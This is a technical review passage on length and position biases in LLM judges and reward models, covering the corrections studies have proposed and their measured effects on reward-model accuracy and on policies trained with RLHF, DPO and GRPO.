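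Xu and colleagues collected such data from four open judges. They made a plain and an elaborated version of each list of statements and compared all the versions with each other. When they gave every version its own score, the data again contained no information about k. When they gave both versions of a list the same score, some values of k within 1 of the estimate fitted better than others. With only eight lists, the best value in that range made the data about 49,000 times more probable than the worst. The evidence grew rapidly as they added lists, up to the maximum of 40.

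This works because the researchers knew that the added clauses contained no facts. With ordinary responses, someone has to rewrite the text to change its length, and the longer version may gain a helpful example or a new mistake. The estimate also applies only to the kind of length that the researchers added. GPT-4o-mini reacted in opposite ways to elaboration and filler, so one k can't describe both. A team would need separate renderings for the kinds of extra text that are common in its data, such as repetition, caveats and worked examples. It could show the same renderings to its human raters to find out whether their preferences match the judge's.

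### Length corrections in use

The most common corrections for length don't use paired renderings. In 2024, Yann Dubois and others introduced the length-controlled win rate for the AlpacaEval leaderboard, where a judge compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a reference model. Hu and colleagues describe it as a regression's prediction of the judge's choices, with the part that depends on length removed. They report that it gives similar results for concise and verbose answers and agrees better with human preferences than the raw win rate does.

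A regression of this kind can estimate a length effect because it gives each model a single score instead of scoring each response. That score stays the same across hundreds of instructions while the length of the model's answers varies. But the analyst has to assume that the model's longer answers aren't also its better ones.

Hu and colleagues instead compare answers of similar length. Their test, AdapAlpaca, has reference answers of several lengths and uses one from the same length range as the answer under test. They applied it to models trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO raised win rates on both AlpacaEval and AdapAlpaca, but by less on AdapAlpaca, so part of the gain on AlpacaEval came with longer answers. Matching lengths makes the comparison fairer, but it can't show whether a model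 has chosen a suitable length, because an 800-word answer to a question that needs one sentence is compared with a similarly long one.

For training, a team can balance the data so that the longer response is preferred in exactly half of the pairs. A reward model then gains nothing by relying on length alone. In the test data that Zhao and colleagues used, raters preferred the longer response in 58% of pairs. Balancing 1,000 such pairs by deletion would require dropping 160 in which the longer response won. If raters chose some of those responses for their content, the balanced data would understate how often a fuller answer is better.

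Researchers have also put length terms into the reward model itself. Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, plotted a reward model's scores for 4,000 responses and found that they rose strongly with length. To counter this, they trained a small second model alongside the main one. They added noise to the small model's input so that it would learn simple patterns such as length, and the main model would be less likely to learn them. They discarded the small model after training.

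Zhao and colleagues compare three later approaches. A length penalty subtracts a fixed amount per token from the reward. ODIN gives the reward model separate outputs for length and quality. Their own method, FiMi-RM, fits a curve of reward against length, then trains the reward model to produce scores uncorrelated with that curve. The curve rose steeply up to about 100 tokens and then flattened, so a fixed penalty per token would be too weak for short responses or too strong for long ones.

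The table shows how often each reward model, built on Qwen2.5-7B, agreed with the human labels.

| Reward model | All pairs | Preferred response longer | Preferred response shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 70.1% | 80.7% | 56.9% |
| Length penalty | 70.5% | 79.8% | 59.0% |
| ODIN | 70.1% | 78.6% | 59.5% |
| FiMi-RM | 69.8% | 73.6% | 65.7% |

FiMi-RM gained accuracy on pairs where the preferred response was shorter and lost it on pairs where the preferred response was longer. Zhao and colleagues argue that the loss isn't a real decline, because a model that only counted words would score 100% on the second group. That is true, but similar accuracy in both groups is the right goal only if length is unrelated to quality, and they doubt that it is.

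Using the reward models to select answers gives better evidence. When the reward model picked one of eight answers written by a language model, FiMi-RM raised the length-controlled win rate from 68.3% with no correction to 72.6%, and the picked answers were about 15% shorter. The raw win rate also rose, from 73.8% to 76.4%, even though the judge, GPT-4, tends to favour longer answers. The improvement therefore doesn't depend on the length control built into the score.

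### Over-correction

Some reward models now penalize length too much. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on school maths problems. Each problem had an incorrect answer, a correct answer of similar length, and a longer version of the correct answer, averaging 477 words instead of 171. A reward model that judged only correctness would prefer both correct versions to the incorrect one equally often.

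Length affected the choices of all five models. An older model from 2023 chose the correct answer more often when it was long. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, chose it less often when it was long, and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long right one. Extra length in a maths solution may deserve a small penalty, but a wrong result should carry a larger one.

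Fein and colleagues propose a correction that can work in either direction. They average a reward model's internal activations separately for long and concise correct answers, take the difference between the averages, and remove the component along that difference from the activations before the model calculates its score. This narrowed the gap in scores between the long and concise versions. Average accuracy across the five models fell from 70.1% to 69.3% on RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models. When they used each reward model to choose among 64 answers to the same prompt, the average size of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.10 to 0.04, and the length-controlled win rate rose for four of the five models.

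The correlation between length and reward score can mislead if it pools answers to different prompts. A request for an essay may get long answers with high scores, while a request for a date gets short answers with low scores. A reward model could then show a positive correlation overall and still score the shorter answer to each request higher. Selection and training depend on how the scores of answers to the same prompt compare.

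*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, reports this problem in a correction published by Zeyu Huang and others in 2025. The correction estimates the length-related part of each reward from responses of similar length and subtracts it. On AlpacaEval prompts, this reduced the average size of the pooled correlation from 0.316 to 0.037. Within prompts, however, all four newer reward models ended up favouring shorter answers, and for three of them the correlation was stronger than before the correction.

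Zhao and colleagues describe a 2025 method by Yuyan Bu and others that addresses over-correction by analysing the prompt and adjusting the weight of length accordingly. This fits the idea that length is a merit in some answers and a fault in others, although the reward model still needs information about which answers are which.

### When another bias takes the place of length

A correction can also succeed in shortening responses but make them worse in another way. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with reinforcement learning and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens. They ran each version four times. As the penalty increased:

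- The average response shrank from 204 to 170 tokens.
- The model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84.
- Its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%.
- Its confidence became a poorer guide to whether an answer was right.

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Training without the penalty didn't change confidence or TriviaQA accuracy, so the penalty caused the changes in both.

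Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. They attribute it to a length penalty discouraging expressions of doubt, which take up words, and to reward models already favouring confident answers. Fein and colleagues had found this preference in all five of their reward models. Average accuracy dropped by 22.6% when the correct answer began with an admission of uncertainty.

This explains the small rise in confidence well. The fall in accuracy was much larger and may have another cause, such as the model recalling fewer relevant facts because it was writing less before answering. Either way, someone who looked only at response length and multiple-choice scores would have concluded that the penalty worked.

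Lamparth and colleagues also prove that tests on a fixed set of responses can't rule out such failures. They construct cases with the same reward model, the same correction and the same value for every test score, but different starting points for the language model being trained. In one case the correction succeeds. In others it shifts the bias to another feature or makes the answers worse. The test set can't distinguish these cases because training leads each model to write responses that the set doesn't contain.

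A survey of 30 published works on reducing such biases found none that reported enough to show that a bias had gone and had not been replaced by another. Twelve showed better results from the trained or selected responses but did not track other features that might have changed. This doesn't mean the methods failed, since a small increase in confidence may be acceptable if the answers are also shorter and more accurate.

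They propose testing a correction by using it. A team would briefly train a model with the corrected reward, or use the reward to select among many answers, and repeat this with at least two different starting models. It would then report changes in length, confidence and agreement with the user's opinions, along with correctness. They acknowledge that this test covers only the features the team measures, so the bias could still move to a feature it doesn't measure.

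## What order effects do to reward models and the policies trained on them

A position effect can reach a pointwise reward model only through its labels. A pairwise reward model reads two responses in order, so it can develop its own position effect and apply it every time it gives a reward.

### Smaller score gaps

When raters with a constant position effect b label pairs in random order, a pointwise reward model learns score gaps that are too small. As shown earlier, the gaps between close responses are multiplied by c = 4σ(b)(1 − σ(b)), which is 0.42 for b = 2.

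If every gap shrinks by the same positive factor c, the learned reward is c·r plus a constant that is the same for all responses to a prompt. In best-of-n selection, a language model writes n responses and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Multiplying all the scores by c and adding the same constant doesn't change which is highest, so compression doesn't affect the choice.

Reinforcement learning is more sensitive to the size of the gaps. Its usual objective for the model in training, called the policy, is

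average reward − β × KL divergence from the reference policy.

The reference policy is normally the model as it was before this stage of training. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from it, and β sets how much that movement costs. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, give the policy that maximizes this objective:

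π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β).

Replacing r with c·r gives exp(c·r/β), which equals exp(r/(β/c)). Compression therefore has the same effect as raising the weight of the penalty for leaving the reference policy from β to β/c. For b = 2, the penalty is effectively 2.4 times as strong.

If the reference policy writes two responses equally often, their true scores differ by 0.4, and β = 0.1, a policy trained on the true reward would write the better one e⁴ ≈ 55 times as often as the other, or 98% of the time. With gaps compressed to 0.42 of their true size, the ratio falls to 5.4 and the share to 84%, still above the initial 50%. Lowering β from 0.1 to 0.042 would restore the 98%.

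The same algebra applies to DPO, which has no separate reward model. DPO uses β·log(π/π_ref) as the reward of a response, so it also scores responses one at a time.

Some training methods undo compression. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples several responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. If all the reward gaps in a group shrink by the same factor, the standard deviation does too, so the factor almost completely cancels.

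### Compression that varies between tasks

A single β cannot correct for compression that varies. DeepSeek-V3.1's b on news summaries was about 2.0 with the article first and −0.6 with the article last. Compression depends on the size of b, not its sign, so these values give factors of 0.42 and 0.92. If a team's labels had the first b on technical questions and the second on casual chat, the effective penalty on the policy would be 2.4β for technical questions and 1.1β for chat. Lowering β enough for the technical questions would let the policy move too far on chat, where it could more easily exploit mistakes in the reward.

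GRPO's scaling would correct for this difference between prompts, but not for its effect on how the reward model weighs one quality against another. Suppose the reward model learns the value of accuracy mainly from the technical questions and the value of a friendly tone mainly from the chats. It then scores two answers to a new prompt. One is better by 0.5 for accuracy and worse by 0.3 for tone, so it should lead by 0.2. The learned reward gives it

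0.42 × 0.5 − 0.92 × 0.3 = −0.07,

and the less accurate answer wins. Even best-of-n selection now makes the wrong choice, although the labels came in a perfectly balanced order.

### When a feature goes with the favoured slot

An unbalanced order causes a different kind of error. In the earlier example, showing a new model's responses first 80% of the time gave it a score lead of 0.35 over an equally good model. If the new model has a recognizable style, such as opening with a compliment, a pointwise reward model can learn to give that style a bonus of up to 0.35.

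The bonus then applies to any response in that style, whoever wrote it. Unlike compression, which slows a policy's learning, an unbalanced order can therefore teach the policy a habit that no rater wanted. With β = 0.1, reinforcement learning would multiply the odds of writing that way by e^3.5, or about 33, so a policy that opened half of its answers with a compliment would end up doing so in 97% of them.

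### Pairwise reward models that favour a slot

A pairwise reward model can have a large position effect even after training on preference data. *AesRM* (2026), a study of reward models for video, found that swapping the two videos changed the preference of UniRM, an existing pairwise model, for 29.9% of pairs on one benchmark and 10.4% on another. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that RRM-7B, a pairwise reward model for text, scored 75.8% on a test of instruction following with the responses in one order and 29.6% in the other. The average is 52.7%, barely better than guessing. That paper's own training procedure randomizes the order whenever it collects a reward.

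*Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) measures position bias as the difference between accuracy in the original order and in the reversed order. This works only if the benchmark usually has the better response in the same slot. If the better responses are split evenly between the slots, a model that always picks the first response scores 50% in both orders, and the difference is zero.

In *One Worse Image Flips the Winner*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied such an effect during training. They fine-tuned the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with GRPO, using Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads both images and text, as the judge. At each step, the generator made eight images for each of eight prompts. The judge compared every pair of images for the same prompt, and an image's reward was the share of its comparisons it won.

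In one version, the judge saw each pair once, with the image generated earlier shown first. Over 716,800 comparisons, the first-shown image won 62.5% of the time. The first image in a group of eight was shown first in all seven of its comparisons, and the eighth was always shown second. Mean reward therefore fell from 0.625 for the first image to 0.376 for the last, although the sampling order had nothing to do with the images' content. When the judge saw each pair in both orders and the researchers summed its log-odds, the mean reward was 0.50 at every position in the group.

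The researchers then compared the trained generators with the original on 1,200 prompts, using HPSv2.1, a separate model that predicts which images people prefer, to choose between their images. The table also shows how well the judge picked the best of eight images with each way of asking it. On this scale, 0% means picking at random and 100% means always picking the image that HPSv2.1 scored highest.

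| How the judge gave its verdicts | Win rate over the original generator, 200 steps | Win rate, 600 steps | Best-of-eight selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in one order | 62.6% | 68.1% | 47.7% |
| Pairs in both orders, counting votes | 63.2% | 69.9% | 56.1% |
| Pairs in both orders, adding log-odds | 66.4% | 74.3% | 64.2% |
| All eight images in one message | 55.0% | 58.6% | 47.5% |
| Each image rated alone from 1 to 10 | 56.2% | not run | 43.1% |

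Asking the judge about each pair in both orders and counting its votes removes the advantage of being shown first, but it raised the win rate at 200 steps by only 0.6 points, well within the variation between training runs. Summing the log-odds from the two orders instead brought a larger gain, probably because it also ranks the pairs that votes leave tied. On a benchmark of close images, the judge's two answers disagreed for 45% of pairs.

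Across 24 runs of each method, adding log-odds scored 3.4 points higher than one-order judging (95% interval 0.5 to 6.4) and 2.6 points higher than two-order votes (95% interval −0.4 to 5.6). Human raters preferred its images to those from one-order training in 54.6% of 1,500 judgments, and to those from two-order votes in 53.1%, though chance could explain the second result.

The small harm from one-order judging makes sense, because a good image is as likely to come first in its group as last, so the undeserved rewards average out over many groups and mostly add noise. The noise is also small. If the verdicts ranked eight images perfectly, their rewards would rise in equal steps from 0 to 1, and the shift due to sampling order has only about 6% of the variance of those rewards. Chang and colleagues call the results consistent with added noise but don't claim to have shown the cause.

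Order bias harms best-of-eight selection more, because each group yields only one choice and the bias can't average out. The judge picks too many of the images that came first. The bias would also harm training more if the order were related to content. For example, if a program sorted the responses by length before the judge compared them, a preference for the first slot would reward short or long responses, whichever came first.

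Rating each image alone removes the order within a pair, but it gave much weaker results than comparing pairs. The researchers attribute this to ratings that were too coarse to separate close images. Order can also affect single ratings when the judge reads a rubric. In the study of rotated score lists described earlier, Xu and colleagues found that reordering the rubric changed the top-ranked candidate in 21% to 38% of cases for GPT-OSS-120B, the judge with the least average bias.

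Showing all eight images together also allows weaker images to affect which one wins. The researchers added images that the judge considered worse than the leading candidates. With five judges, the choice of added image changed the winner in 22 to 31 percentage points more sets than near-identical copies of one bad image did. Averaging over display orders didn't solve this for the two judges they checked. The problem doesn't arise when a judge sees only two images at a time, because there is no third image to affect the choice.

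Comparing all the pairs in both orders takes 56 calls to the judge per group. On one GPU, a training step took 81.2 seconds with this method, compared with 43.6 seconds with a single call per group. The generator trained for 200 steps on the slower reward still beat the one trained for 600 steps on the faster reward, even though the 600-step run used more computing time in total.

### Labelling in both orders

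Teams that use AI labels have averaged over both orders for several years. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, did so in an early comparison of AI and human feedback at Google. Their judge chose between responses "1" and "2", and they used the probabilities it gave to the two answers instead of only its final choice. They asked about each pair in both orders and averaged the results into a soft label, such as 0.6 for one response and 0.4 for the other. The loss for a pointwise reward model with a soft label p in favour of response i is

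−p · log σ(r_i − r_j) − (1 − p) · log σ(r_j − r_i).

The judges were three sizes of Google's PaLM 2 model, and the position effect varied widely among them when they compared summaries.

| Judge | Same slot preferred in both orders | Slot favoured in those cases |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 L | 18% | First, 94% of the time |
| PaLM 2 S | 21% | Second, 91% of the time |
| PaLM 2 XS | 56% | Second, 99% of the time |

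Even labels from the smallest judge were good enough to train on. Human evaluators preferred the resulting policy's summaries to the starting model's 68% of the time, compared with 71% when the largest judge supplied the labels. The averaged probabilities still contained information about quality in pairs where the judge favored the same position in both orders. If a judge gives a response a 90% chance of being better when it comes first and a 20% chance when it comes second, the first position wins both times, but the average of 55% shows a slight preference for that response.

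Averaging probabilities still shrinks the gaps, and severely for a judge as biased as PaLM 2 XS. A team that has the probabilities can instead average the log-odds and convert the result back into a soft label.

### Training a pairwise model to ignore order

The most common remedy for a pairwise reward model is to train it on two copies of each comparison, one in each order, with the label changed to match. The preferred response is then in each position in exactly half of the training examples, so the model can't improve its predictions by favouring one position. The extra copies don't help a pointwise model because both orders produce the same chosen/rejected record.

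For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues trained a pairwise model that writes a justification before naming the better response, with and without order-swapped copies of the training pairs. It scored 88.1% on RewardBench with the copies and 86.8% without them. Most of the gain came from the hardest chat comparisons, where accuracy rose from 76.1% to 82.2%, while accuracy on reasoning fell from 86.0% to 84.9%. The researchers think the copies helped by reducing position effects, but the copies also doubled the number of training examples, which could account for part of the gain. Pointwise Bradley–Terry models trained on the same preferences scored higher, from 91.5% to 94.1%.

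Swapped copies don't correct the labels. If a rater chose i only because it came first, the second copy labels i the winner from the second slot too. The model stops associating the slot with winning, but it still learns from the rater's mistake, just as a pointwise model would.

A team can also penalize the reward model for changing its answer. Xu, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF*, put both copies of each comparison in the same training batch and used the loss

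prediction loss + 0.1 × (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the model gives to the same response winning when it comes first and second. The squared term is the quantity that the repeat test described earlier estimates from reversals. The researchers kept its weight small on purpose, to preserve some difference between the positions.

Their model, trained on 261,760 human-labelled comparisons, was almost equally accurate in both orders on data similar to its training data, at 68.3% and 68.4%. On prompts from a different source, accuracy was 74.4% in one order and 70.5% in the other, so some of the position effect had remained or returned. The researchers don't report results for the same model without the penalty, so the penalty's effect is unknown.

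They also averaged the reward over both orders during reinforcement learning. The reward for a new response was its average probability of beating a fixed reference answer, so a response identical to the reference earned exactly 0.5. A policy trained this way scored 52.3 on their internal tests, compared with 50.9 for one trained with a conventional pointwise reward. The two training methods differ in several other ways, so order alone can't explain the improvement.

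### Rewarding consistent verdicts

Developers also train judges with reinforcement learning, so they can reward consistency directly. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave a judge a reward of 1 for naming the better response and 0 otherwise, and added a reward for verdicts that stayed consistent when the responses switched positions.

The rewards for correctness and consistency are both necessary. If the order is random, a judge that always picks the first response is right half the time, so rewarding only correctness gives it the same average reward as a judge that guesses. If a judge receives a point only when it is right in both orders, one that always picks the first response scores zero, while one that guesses averages a quarter of a point. Rewarding only consistency would also fail, because a judge could receive the full reward by always choosing the longer response.

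*ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists JudgeBench results for J1 and other judges, counting an item as correct only if the judge was right in both orders. Guessing would score 25% on this measure. The 8-billion-parameter version of J1 scored 42.0%, compared with 30.2% for EvalPlanner, a judge of the same size.

ConsistRM trains a judge without human labels. The judge earns a reward for agreeing with the overall tendency of its current and earlier verdicts on the same pair, plus a small bonus if its written critique resembles its other critiques. The judge became more robust to order even though the method doesn't reward consistency between orders. The table shows RewardBench accuracy for judges based on Qwen3-4B.

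| Training | Accuracy in one order | Right in both orders | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.6% | 69.7% | 8.9 points |
| Reinforcement learning with human labels | 80.0% | 71.4% | 8.6 points |
| ConsistRM | 80.3% | 74.2% | 6.1 points |

Training on human labels made the judge more accurate but barely reduced its dependence on order. ConsistRM may have done better because it strengthened the judge's preferences, so the same position effect reversed fewer of them.

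A reward model can show no position effect on average but still show one within smaller groups of comparisons. *Writing-Zero* (2025) describes a pairwise reward model for creative writing that at first favoured the later response. As reinforcement learning went on, the first response's share of wins approached 50%, but it kept varying from batch to batch. The variation fell only when the researchers also weighted the training signal to counter position bias.

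### Symmetry by construction

A team can build a pairwise model so that order cannot affect its output. Let f(i, j) be the log-odds that the model gives to response i when i comes first and j second. The team runs the model in both orders and uses

h(i, j) = ½ · [f(i, j) − f(j, i)].

For any f, swapping i and j changes only the sign of h, so the model is antisymmetric. If it gives i a 70% chance of beating j, it must give j a 30% chance of beating i. Two identical responses always get 50% each. The summed log-odds in the image study have this property, and so does the averaged reward that Xu, Zuo and colleagues used.

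A pointwise model is antisymmetric too, because r_i − r_j changes sign when i and j are swapped. Unlike a pointwise model, a pairwise model can represent circular preferences. Chang and colleagues found cycles of three among images for the same prompt. Reinforcement learning requires one number per response, so they used the share of comparisons each response won, which gives all three members of a cycle the same reward.

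Antisymmetry removes the model's own position effect but not the effect in its training labels. To correct for both, a team can add the position term from the earlier reward-model loss:

loss = −log σ(h(chosen, rejected) + s·b),

with s and b defined as before.

### Consistent and wrong

A judge can give the same verdict in both orders and still be wrong. *FormalRewardBench* (2026) tests whether judges can tell correct from incorrect mathematical proofs written in a language that a computer can check. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave the same verdict in both orders for 98.4% of pairs and was never right in both. Guessing can't explain this result, because it would be right in both orders a quarter of the time. The judge must have preferred some feature of the incorrect proofs, unless the benchmark counted unusable answers as wrong.

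DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B was right for 94.9% of pairs when the correct proof came first, but for only 9.8% when it came second. Averaging over both orders would show that this judge barely distinguishes correct proofs from incorrect ones. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, averaging would change almost nothing, and a reward model trained on its verdicts would learn to prefer bad proofs.

To find and correct consistent errors, a team needs labels from a source it trusts more than the judge. Xia and colleagues combine a large set of AI labels with a small trusted set. Their version of DPO has the loss

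(average loss on the AI-labelled pairs) − (average of [loss with the AI label − loss with the trusted label] on the trusted pairs).

The AI judge also labels the trusted pairs, so the second part measures how much the judge's errors change the loss, and the formula subtracts that amount. The responses in the trusted pairs come from a different source, so the researchers weight those pairs to adjust for the difference.

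They tested this with a judge altered to favour the first of two film reviews when both were almost equally positive. The judge agreed with the trusted labels, which came from a more accurate sentiment model, on 63.0% of pairs. They then trained policies to write positive reviews and measured how often those reviews beat the starting model's.

| Labels used for DPO | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Biased AI labels mixed with 20% trusted labels | 83.1% |
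| The same labels with the correction | 86.8% |
| Trusted labels only | 89.9% |

The policy trained on the uncorrected mixture still improved a great deal, as the algebra for balanced labels predicts, because both responses in each AI-labelled pair came from the same model and their order was unrelated to their content. The correction closed just over half of the remaining gap to trusted labels. Each figure comes from a single trained policy, so chance in training could explain part of the differences. For a pure position effect like this one, having the judge compare each pair in both orders would be a simpler remedy.

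Trusted labels also work on biases that a swap can't reveal. When the researchers altered a judge to favour longer summaries, the correction raised the win rate from 71.8% to 74.6%, while using only trusted labels gave 81.6%. Claude Haiku 5.5 both supplied the trusted labels and decided the win rates in that experiment, so the results show closer agreement with Haiku, not necessarily with people.

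Xia and colleagues also tried a method that repeatedly samples new responses during training. On film reviews, its win rate rose from 73.5% to 86.8% when they added a term based only on the trusted labels. They point out that this term doubles the expected reward part of the objective but leaves the penalty unchanged, which halves the effective β. This is the opposite of what compression does, so some of the improvement may come from the policy being freer to move rather than from better information about preferences.

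Trusted human labels can have a position effect too. If the raters favour the first slot and the better-known model always appears there, the correction will shift the policy towards that model's style. A team should randomize and record the order of the trusted comparisons as well, and because there are few of them, it can often collect each one in both orders.
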